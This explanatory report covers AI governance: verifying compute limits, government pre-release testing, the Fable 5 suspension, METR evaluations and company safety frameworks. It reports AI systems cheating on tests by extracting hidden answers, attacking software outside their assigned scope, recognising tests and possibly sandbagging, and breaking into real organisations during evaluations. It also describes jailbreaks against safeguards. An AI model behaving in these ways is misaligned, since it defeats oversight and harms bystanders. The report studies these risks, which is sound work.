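New chips are relatively easy to track. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Existing chips are harder to track. Of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owner but located the facilities of only 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips could remain unaccounted for after further work.

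Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In its sample, one automated classifier recognised every site above 10 megawatts, roughly the power 10,000 H100s need, but missed all four smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time each facility would need to reach a proposed limit on training compute, again assuming the chips run at half their theoretical speed.

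| H100s | How visible the site is | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months | 6 years | 640 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling resembles that of a hotel or supermarket | 23 days | 8 months | 64 years |
| 10,000 | Usually visible to satellites unless someone hides it | 2 days | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 | Difficult to hide | 6 hours | 2 days | 8 months |

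A training ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP looks enforceable with today's detection methods, at least against a single hidden site. A site too small for satellites to recognise could exceed 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a month, so a ceiling that low does not look enforceable. However, the higher ceiling would gradually become less protective as training methods improve, and lowering it to compensate would make violations harder to find.

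Koopmanschap and Barten note that the 10,000-chip figure is based on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. A government could also hide a larger site. The paper assesses only technical feasibility, so it doesn't consider whether China or the United States would let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

To deal with falling compute requirements, MIRI proposes banning the research that causes them. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, so governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how to check such a ban, and suggests that the ban might also have to cover research that would undermine verification, such as methods for decentralised training. The research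 ban would probably be the hardest part of the agreement to verify, because people can think of a better algorithm without the power and cooling that a data centre needs.

### Cost and concentration of power

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities, give up America's lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They argue that these losses are justified because even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. Whether that argument is convincing depends on how likely extinction is, how much the ban would reduce that risk, and whether a few years of caution would be enough. Scher and colleagues themselves say that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially.

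One argument for a shorter pause is that AI systems could soon do much of the research needed to make more powerful systems safe. MIRI's researchers reply that early systems may be unable to solve the problem or too untrustworthy to be given it. Neither side has much direct evidence, because nobody has yet had to make a superintelligent system safe.

The agreement would also give governments extensive power over computing and research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could abuse this power, but argue that the present course is more dangerous because one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. Their comparison depends on superintelligence being close. If it is decades away, the surveillance would begin long before the danger it was meant to prevent. The initial executive council would consist of only the United States and China, which would also concentrate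 power considerably. Members could go beyond sanctions and disrupt the AI projects of a country that defied the ban, so enforcement could also lead to conflict.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a much more cautious request, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. The number of signatories later passed 1,200.

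The letter doesn't name a ceiling or call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) defended the letter as a request to prepare for later coordination, though he would have gone somewhat further.

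Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem behind the letter: a company that slows down alone would fall behind its rivals. Verification could help by letting a company slow down on the condition that its rivals prove they are doing the same. For automated AI research, training totals would not be enough proof. Inspectors would also need to know how much computation a company's AI agents were using to run experiments and write code, and existing laws do not cover this run-time use.

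The compute thresholds now in law are specific, and developers cannot change them, but they rely on figures that developers supply and nobody checks, and they only partly cover the routes to harm. They are useful for deciding which developers to examine, so their effect on risk depends on the duties they trigger. The proposed ceilings would limit training itself, but no government has adopted one. "Pacing the Frontier" is not binding, and its most useful result would be a verification method that rival companies and governments would trust.

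## Government testing of models before release

Training compute gives only a rough idea of what a model can do. Britain and the United States each have a government body that tries to find out directly, by testing models before developers release them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has also dropped "safety" from its name.

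*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. AISI says it works with companies to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure (*How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*). AISI does not claim to decide whether a company may release a model.

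### How a dangerous-capability evaluation works

Evaluators begin with a threat model, which describes who might use the AI system to do harm, and how. In AISI's best-known cyber test, the threat is an attacker who already has some access to a small company's network and wants to take over all of it.

Evaluators choose tasks based on the threat they are testing for. AISI has 95 short cyber tasks in four tiers of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each one tests a skill such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). A real attack requires many skills in sequence, so AISI also builds "cyber ranges", or simulated networks. One of these, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps. A model that got each step right 95% of the time and could never retry would finish about one attempt in five (0.95³²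 ≈ 0.19).

The developer then gives the evaluators access to the model, often with its safeguards switched off. Attackers sometimes get around safeguards, so evaluators test what the model can do without them, and test the safeguards separately. Hurel and colleagues distinguish "black-box" access, where testers see only the model's answers, from "white-box" access to its weights and training data, with "grey-box" access in between. Deeper access allows better tests but creates more opportunities for theft or leaks, which is one reason developers restrict it.

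How much of a model's ability a test elicits depends in large part on how many tokens the model may use. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on each short task so that it can compare old models with new ones. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit understates what recent models can do. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and the best models were still improving when they reached that limit.

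A score means little without a human baseline. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its short tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It estimates that a person would need 20 hours for The Last Ones. From the short tasks it calculates a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. The yearly growth is:

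growth in a year = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

The revision therefore raised the estimated growth from about 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold a year. The longest tasks are the weakest part of this estimate, because only six take eight hours or more and AISI has few measurements of how long they take people.

Evaluators run each test several times because a model can fail once and succeed on the next attempt. They then report to the developer, which can fix a weakness before the public learns of it. The government may also see the results early. AISI shared its December 2026 findings with the Prime Minister before publishing them, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*.

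### From a weakly defended network to a hardened one

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access. The range had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalize the model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how the model would do against a well-defended network.

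A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts in May. Ten attempts is a small sample, so luck may explain some of the improvement. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a second range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, this stronger version was the one Anthropic gave to its partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. The score AISI published in April therefore understated the capabilities those partners had. Even an accurate pre-release test can fail to reflect the released model if the developer continues training after the test.

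AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it had no planted route for an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. GPT-6 Astra solved it in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The model would almost certainly have failed every time under AISI's usual limit for short tasks.

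These results also have limits, because Zero Energy had automated protection but no human or AI team responding to the attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

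AISI also tests what models do without being asked. In September 2026 it reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out simulated attacks on software outside the scope of its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) notes that OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, and that the model may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. When AISI made the limits of the assignment more explicit, the model still occasionally went beyond them.

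### What the tests changed

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, both published on 12 September 2025, describe the best-documented fixes.

| When | What the testers found | What the developer did | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take control of a user's session | OpenAI fixed them within one business day | OpenAI |
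| May to August 2025 | AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses in the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 against biological misuse | OpenAI changed the product, its enforcement of its rules and the training of its classifiers | OpenAI |
| Before and after the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | CAISI and AISI found several ways around Anthropic's safeguards, including a "universal jailbreak" that worked on many kinds of harmful request | Anthropic patched some weaknesses and restructured the safeguards to deal with the universal jailbreak | Anthropic |

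CAISI at first thought two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. A test that ended after the first pass would have missed the attack. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so the fix protected people who were already using it.

The work on biological misuse is better evidence that government testing adds to a developer's own. OpenAI also ran three other campaigns to test these safeguards, totalling more than 5,000 hours of work, and AISI still found weaknesses, though OpenAI might have found some of them later itself. OpenAI reports that by the end, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to get past the full set of safeguards, and that developing those techniques set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker.

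The companies chose which of these cases to make public, and all of them involve repairing safeguards. None shows that either company delayed or cancelled a release because a government test had found a model too capable. The limited preview of GPT-5.6 did restrict access, but it began before the government's assessment had produced any findings.

Other releases went ahead without a documented change. AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and the short summaries in AISI's list of posts mention no resulting fix or delay. GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* discusses AISI's finding on out-of-scope attacks in its account of the launch, so OpenAI already knew about the finding when it released the model on 3 September 2026. OpenAI did strengthen its protections, but its *Safety overview* (2026)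 attributes this to the model reaching the "Critical" cyber threshold in the company's own safety framework.

AISI published the Zero Energy results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra went on the market. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had stricter safeguards, with an extra security review for customers who wanted broader access. These measures may well reduce misuse, but in the reply as TRT Haber reports it, OpenAI doesn't say that AISI's test prompted them.

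Test results can also help the people who might be attacked. After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as out of date and to take offline any old systems they could not monitor or repair. The NCSC's Peter Haigh said that the advice was not new but had become more urgent. If organisations follow it, AISI's test will have lowered the risk without changing the model.

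### Voluntary access and the plan for federal review

AISI and CAISI get access to unreleased models through voluntary agreements, which give them no power to block a release. On 4 May 2026 the New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering an executive order to create a working group of officials and industry executives, which would plan government access to new models before release. One option was to put the National Security Agency, the national cyber director and the director of national intelligence in charge of the reviews. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review would not necessarily have stopped a release. On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI.

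An executive order on AI innovation and security followed on 2 June. Its measures included a clearinghouse through which agencies share information about software vulnerabilities. At the end of that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, as well as staff and computing power for government testing. Anthropic described the standard it hoped to develop with the government and other companies as "voluntary". The May plan had thus led to more testing by agreement, at least at Anthropic, but not to a licensing system.

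### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Ten days after the order, the government used a much stronger power. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. On 12 June, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release*.

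The letter was an export control directive that required Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it complied by suspending both models for everyone. The suspension of Fable 5 and the reported US restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's models were therefore the same event.

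Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that the company had received only verbal evidence. The directive was prompted by a report from Amazon researchers, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* says the administration believed that the models' cyber abilities, combined with the reported bypass, could endanger national security if foreign actors used them.

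Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the suspension denied attackers very little they couldn't get elsewhere. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and it is also the main source for what the Amazon report contained.

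The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days. Public access returned on 1 July. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

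This episode is clear evidence that government pressure changed a developer's safeguards, but weak evidence for pre-release testing. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, in a joint effort that took thousands of hours and found no universal jailbreak. A different finding, by a private company's researchers, then led to the order. CAISI's documented role in resolving the dispute was to check the repair.

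Export law was also awkward for this purpose. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of its kind of export control powers. The directive distinguished users by nationality, so an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to verify citizenship. Meanwhile, Anthropic's partners lost a tool for finding and repairing flaws in their own software.

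Officials didn't publish a standard that a model had to meet to avoid the same treatment. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Lutnick told Axios on 1 September that Anthropic had "done what we asked". Two days later a Pentagon official said the company was still a "supply chain risk" for defence, a label it had received after refusing to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Neither remark specified how secure another developer's next model would have to be.

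### Should testers be able to block a release?

Hatheway argues that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. She also objects that a working group designed with the companies under review would not be independent, and that CAISI describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. For comparison, she points to medicines, which companies must test in clinical trials under rules set by the Food and Drug Administration. Under voluntary testing, executives at a few companies still decide what happens after a bad result.

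Defenders of the voluntary system reply that it gives testers earlier and deeper access than a legal duty probably would. OpenAI let AISI examine unfinished safeguards, read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors and test without being banned for suspicious behaviour. Anthropic gave government testers live scores from its classifiers, and the two sides communicated daily at critical times. A company that feared a veto might hand over only what the law required, shortly before the launch, and have its lawyers check every answer.

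That concern is serious, because people are more candid with someone who is helping them than with someone who can punish them. But a law could set a minimum level of access and leave companies free to offer more. It could also give the power to block a release to a separate regulator, so that AISI or CAISI could keep working informally with engineers. The argument for voluntary access also relies on the companies that cooperated most. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined CAISI's testing agreements only in May 2026, and if a developer refuses access altogether, the government can't test its model before release.

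AISI's record is some reassurance that a tester can depend on a company's goodwill without softening its findings. It published its unflattering results on GPT-6 Astra in September, and OpenAI still let it test GPT-6.2 Astra before that model's release in November. A finding that threatened a profitable launch would be a harder test.

Anthropic has called for a legal power to block unsafe releases, through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It did so in its statement on the suspension of Fable 5, so the request was partly a complaint that no such process existed. Still, the request weakens the claim that any power to block releases would end cooperation, because Anthropic is one of the two companies that gave testers the deepest access.

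Government testing provides a good independent check, although companies decide how much access to give. It isn't binding, because a bad result has no fixed consequence and a developer can stop taking part. The Fable 5 directive did have consequences, but it enforced no published standard that Anthropic could have followed in advance. The repairs made in 2025 are good evidence that testing strengthened safeguards against misuse, but there is still no evidence that testing has kept a dangerous model off the market.

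## What test results can show, and the harm testing has caused

A regulator with the power to block a release would need to know what a test result means. In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in which the same runs gave a score of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

### The 50% time horizon

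The hours are hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which works like AISI's time horizon but uses a success rate of 50% instead of 80%. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of this form:

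P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If h is two hours and β is 1 (a value chosen for easy arithmetic), the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. It doesn't measure how long the model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people do. The success rate is an average, and results vary between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about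 a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to the task, so someone who already knew the project would often be quicker.

To place the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that the model completes and tasks that it fails, and it has been running out of tasks that models fail. Only five of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, and used estimates for the rest.

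The shortage was already visible in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR now says any figure above 16 hours from this suite is unreliable.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

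METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
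|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

The estimates differ so much because a few long tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%. If METR scores cheating on those tasks as failure, the crossing point falls within the range of task lengths the suite covers. If it scores cheating as success, too few failures remain among the long tasks, and the crossing point comes from extending the curve far beyond the longest ones. Leaving out the runs with cheating removes all the data for several of the most informative tasks. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

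None of these scoring rules gives the right answer. A run that ended in cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly, so scoring it as a failure may understate the model's ability. Scoring it as a success gives credit for a different skill, finding flaws in a test environment, though that skill is also worrying. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

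METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but it depends partly on OpenAI's own figures, and the long-term trend can't reliably predict the capabilities of a model that departs from it.

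METR also disclosed that OpenAI had to approve the published text and had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR says the review didn't alter its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Harder tasks and real work

METR has since built a harder suite, and Kinniment and colleagues published its results on 20 November 2026. The suite adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the frontier time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

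The models did worse on work that required judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Tests of ordinary office work support the same conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of Epoch AI reports giving six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. Naam uses OpenAI and Google data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that models handle much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks imply. The length of tasks that models completed inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

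This is good evidence against reading a time horizon as a forecast of when AI will replace researchers. It is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker, unlike an employer, doesn't need reliably good work and can discard a hundred failed attempts and use the one that worked. Models have also improved fastest on tasks where success is easy to check, and breaking into a computer is one of those tasks.

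Outside testers often have little time for the harder measurements. A time-horizon evaluation normally takes METR at least one to two weeks. METR (2026) had 10 business days of access for its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly. It asked whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic, and said it was not verifying compliance with any threshold in the company's policies.

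### What ten attempts can establish

Luck matters a great deal in a small test. Suppose a model fails a task in all 10 attempts. If its true success rate is p, the chance of ten straight failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

A model that succeeds about a quarter of the time could get a score of zero. Three successes in 10 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from roughly 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 7%, an evaluator would see three or more successes in only about one in 40 such tests, and at 65%, three or fewer would be about as rare.

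Claude Mythos Preview had this score, 3 in 10, on AISI's simulated company network in April. The newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 26% to 88%, so the two ranges overlap widely. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts on the hardened network are much more informative, because they put its true rate above about 78%.

Ruling out rare successes takes many more runs. To show at 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 300 failures in a row. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on the hardened network cost $168, so 300 runs would cost about $50,000 for a single task. Yet a 1% success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a defender may notice the first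 few, but an attacker can also spread them over many targets.

### Why a failed test doesn't prove safety

These calculations cover only chance variation between runs with the same prompts, tools and budget, so they can't predict how the model would do with better prompts and tools or a larger budget. A model that completes an attack once under fair conditions has the ability, but a model that never does may still have it, because the evaluators may have given it an awkward tool or stopped it too early.

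Elicitation narrows this gap. Before METR runs its main suite, it tries the model on a smaller set of tasks, chooses the agent software that suits it, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens. A developer that wants to release the model has little commercial reason to search harder for abilities. A small token budget alone can keep a test from revealing an ability, and would have done so in AISI's test on a hardened network.

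Different testers can also reach different conclusions about the same model. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse on some biological tasks than its predecessor. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that one outside evaluator, Sequitur Research, found large improvements, while another, SecureBio, found both gains and losses. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, which researchers call sandbagging. That is possible, but the disagreement could also come from the testers' use of different tasks, from noise, or from differences in how well they drew out the model's abilities.

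### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, published a study of training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by hiding relevant information from a user. In OpenAI's o3 model, the training cut covert behaviour from 13% of test responses to 0.4%.

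The researchers could not attribute all of that improvement to better behaviour, because the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. When the researchers manipulated this belief, models acted covertly less often if they thought they were in a test and more often if they did not. In one experimental training run, the rate at which the model mentioned a test in its reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6%. These figures may understate how often the model recognised a test, since it can do so without mentioning it.

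Recent models seem to recognise tests more often. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and OpenAI's November 2026 system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The system card's finding is a comparison between two models, not a rate comparable to the 20.6%.

Passing a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model can recognise that it is being tested. Suppose, for example, that a model is equally likely to be well behaved or badly behaved. A well-behaved model always passes the test. A badly behaved one passes 40% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and always if it does.

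| Share of tests that a badly behaved model recognises | Chance that a model which passes is well behaved |
|---|---|
| None | 71% |
| Half | 59% |
| All | 50% |

In the last row, the evaluator has learned nothing from the test. A bad result is more informative, because few models would have a reason to behave worse when they suspect a test. But a model that mistakes real systems for simulated ones may behave worse because it sees no reason for restraint.

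GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring caught the model misbehaving in other incidents inside the company, which OpenAI shared. METR found this reassuring because the same monitoring would probably catch more serious tendencies too. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might only have learned to avoid detection. This reasoning is sound, but it means that no test score can show a developer whether a model behaves better or is just more careful. METR thinks outsiders would need deep access to a company's internal systems to tell the difference.

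### The biology trial

A test can measure an ability accurately and still be a poor guide to harm. Leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, but these tests don't measure the manual skill that laboratory work requires. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial run to address this gap.

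Researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with the internet alone. The participants attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus. The researchers registered their plan in advance, so they could not choose the most striking result afterwards. The main outcome was completing the core series of tasks, which 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did.

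Those percentages are 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one person's success accounts for most of the difference. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It is much better evidence against a very large effect, such as AI enabling half of novices to finish.

The researchers also pooled the individual tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from about 0.7 to 2.6, which includes both a moderate hindrance and a large benefit. This analysis deserves less weight than the one they had registered, because they chose it after seeing the data. Models of that time probably helped novices a little or not at all, and written tests probably exaggerated the help.

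The trial ended in August 2025, and developers have replaced the models it tested several times since. Newer models may give better advice or guide a beginner through a longer procedure, and people have had another year to learn how to use them. The result therefore can't show that the models of late 2026 are safe. The method remains useful, but when a trial takes half a year to plan, run and publish, the models it tested will usually be out of date by the time the results appear. The participants were also beginners, so the trial is weak evidence of how much AI could help a trained biologist.

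### Break-ins during evaluations

During 2026, cybersecurity testing caused real harm that nobody intended when several models under evaluation broke into systems that were not part of the test.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, the earliest in April. A malicious software package Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. Meta and Google also disclosed that year that models had entered real organisations' systems during evaluations. OpenAI's best-known case is the July attack on Hugging Face, but *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum post, reports that agents in another set of evaluations breached OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July.

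Government testers have had the same problem. AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 runs. If each occurred in a different run, that is about 16% of runs (95% interval roughly 10% to 23%). Even 10% would be far too high for a test that can affect other people's computers.

The conditions that make a cyber evaluation informative also make mistakes dangerous. Testers give the model hacking tools, a large budget and a goal, and often switch off its safeguards. If the test network has an unintended exit, a model about as well equipped as the attacker it was meant to imitate can enter the systems of people who never agreed to take part.

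Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. OpenAI reported in its November system card that it had expanded its monitoring for misaligned behaviour and "strengthened containment for internal training and evaluation". These changes address the right failure, but so far only OpenAI has said that its containment is stronger. An outside team could check this by trying to get out of the test network before any model runs there, and by confirming that someone can stop a run quickly.

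Stricter containment can make test results less reliable. A model cut off from the internet can't download the tools that a real attacker would use, so its score may understate the danger. An artificial network is also easier for the model to recognise as a test. Simulated copies of internet services would help with both problems, but would require much more work from the evaluators. Halting external evaluations prevents accidents but leaves outsiders knowing less about the next model.

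The known break-ins did far less damage than the catastrophes the tests are meant to prevent, and they gave defenders a stronger warning than any score from a simulated network could. They still count against testing under the sixth question, because the harm would not have happened without the evaluations. The answer to the fifth question, whether a testing duty addresses its route to harm, depends on what the duty treats as a pass. A rule that accepts a low score as proof of safety would reward weak elicitation, so it should at least set the number of runs, the token budget and the elicitation effort. It should also require someone other than the developer to check the containment before the test starts.

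## Company safety frameworks and the decisions they changed

A safety framework ties each capability threshold to the safeguards that a model above it needs. It is meant to settle what a test result requires before the week of a planned launch, when even a developer that tested carefully might still argue about it. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A framework is easy to follow when it requires nothing inconvenient, so the most informative decisions are those that made a company give up money or time.

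### From a threshold to a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it. The model could find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them, without human help. Or it could plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. OpenAI tests for these abilities with benchmarks and expert assessments. A model at this level needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

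OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards are good enough. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), an internal Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

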